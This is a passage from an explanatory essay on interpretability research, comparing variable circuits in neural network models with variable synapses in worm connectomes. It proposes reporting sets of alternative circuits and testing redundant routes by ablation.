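| Item outside the core | A synapse that one animal has and another may lack | An edge that is always in the model but that only some runs select |
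| Two records of one specimen differ | At least one is wrong | Both may be right |
| Way to test the core | Look for it in more animals | Run it alone, then remove it |

Whether a worm has a variable synapse is a physical fact about that animal, so better images of it could settle the question even if no other worm has the synapse. But it may stay unclear whether a non-core edge belongs in a circuit, even with better measurements, because the model may work with either that edge or another.

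The frequencies also have different causes. How often a synapse appears depends on the annotators and on how precisely worms develop, whereas how often an edge appears in circuits depends partly on the search's cutoff and the order in which it tries edges. Selection in 60% of runs therefore does not mean that an edge has a 60% chance of being real.

### Reporting a set of circuits

Researchers could report the whole set of such circuits instead of reconciling them into a single graph. To build the set, they would run the search several times, sometimes with a penalty for reusing edges. They would then test each circuit on every other circuit's prompts, keeping only its edges and using the same ablation throughout.

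Circuits that pass each other's tests can go into one set. Those that fail probably belong in separate sets, as with many of the task variants that Rai and colleagues tested. Grouping circuits this way keeps different mechanisms separate without treating every difference in edges as a difference in mechanism.

Listing every circuit would soon become impractical. If a behaviour needs one edge from each of ten pairs, it has 1,024 minimal circuits, but ten statements of the form "this edge or that one" describe them all. A report could therefore list the edges that every circuit needs, then each group of alternatives and how many edges from it are necessary.

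Such a rule makes predictions. For three routes, the possibilities are:

| Routes left intact | If any one is enough | If any two are enough | If all three are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Works | Works | Works |
| Two | Works | Works | Fails |
| One | Works | Fails | Fails |
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |

Testing every combination of three routes takes eight experiments. Thirty routes would take more than a billion, so researchers would have to test a sample. The last row, where all the listed routes are removed, is always worth testing, because if the behaviour survives, the list is missing at least one route.
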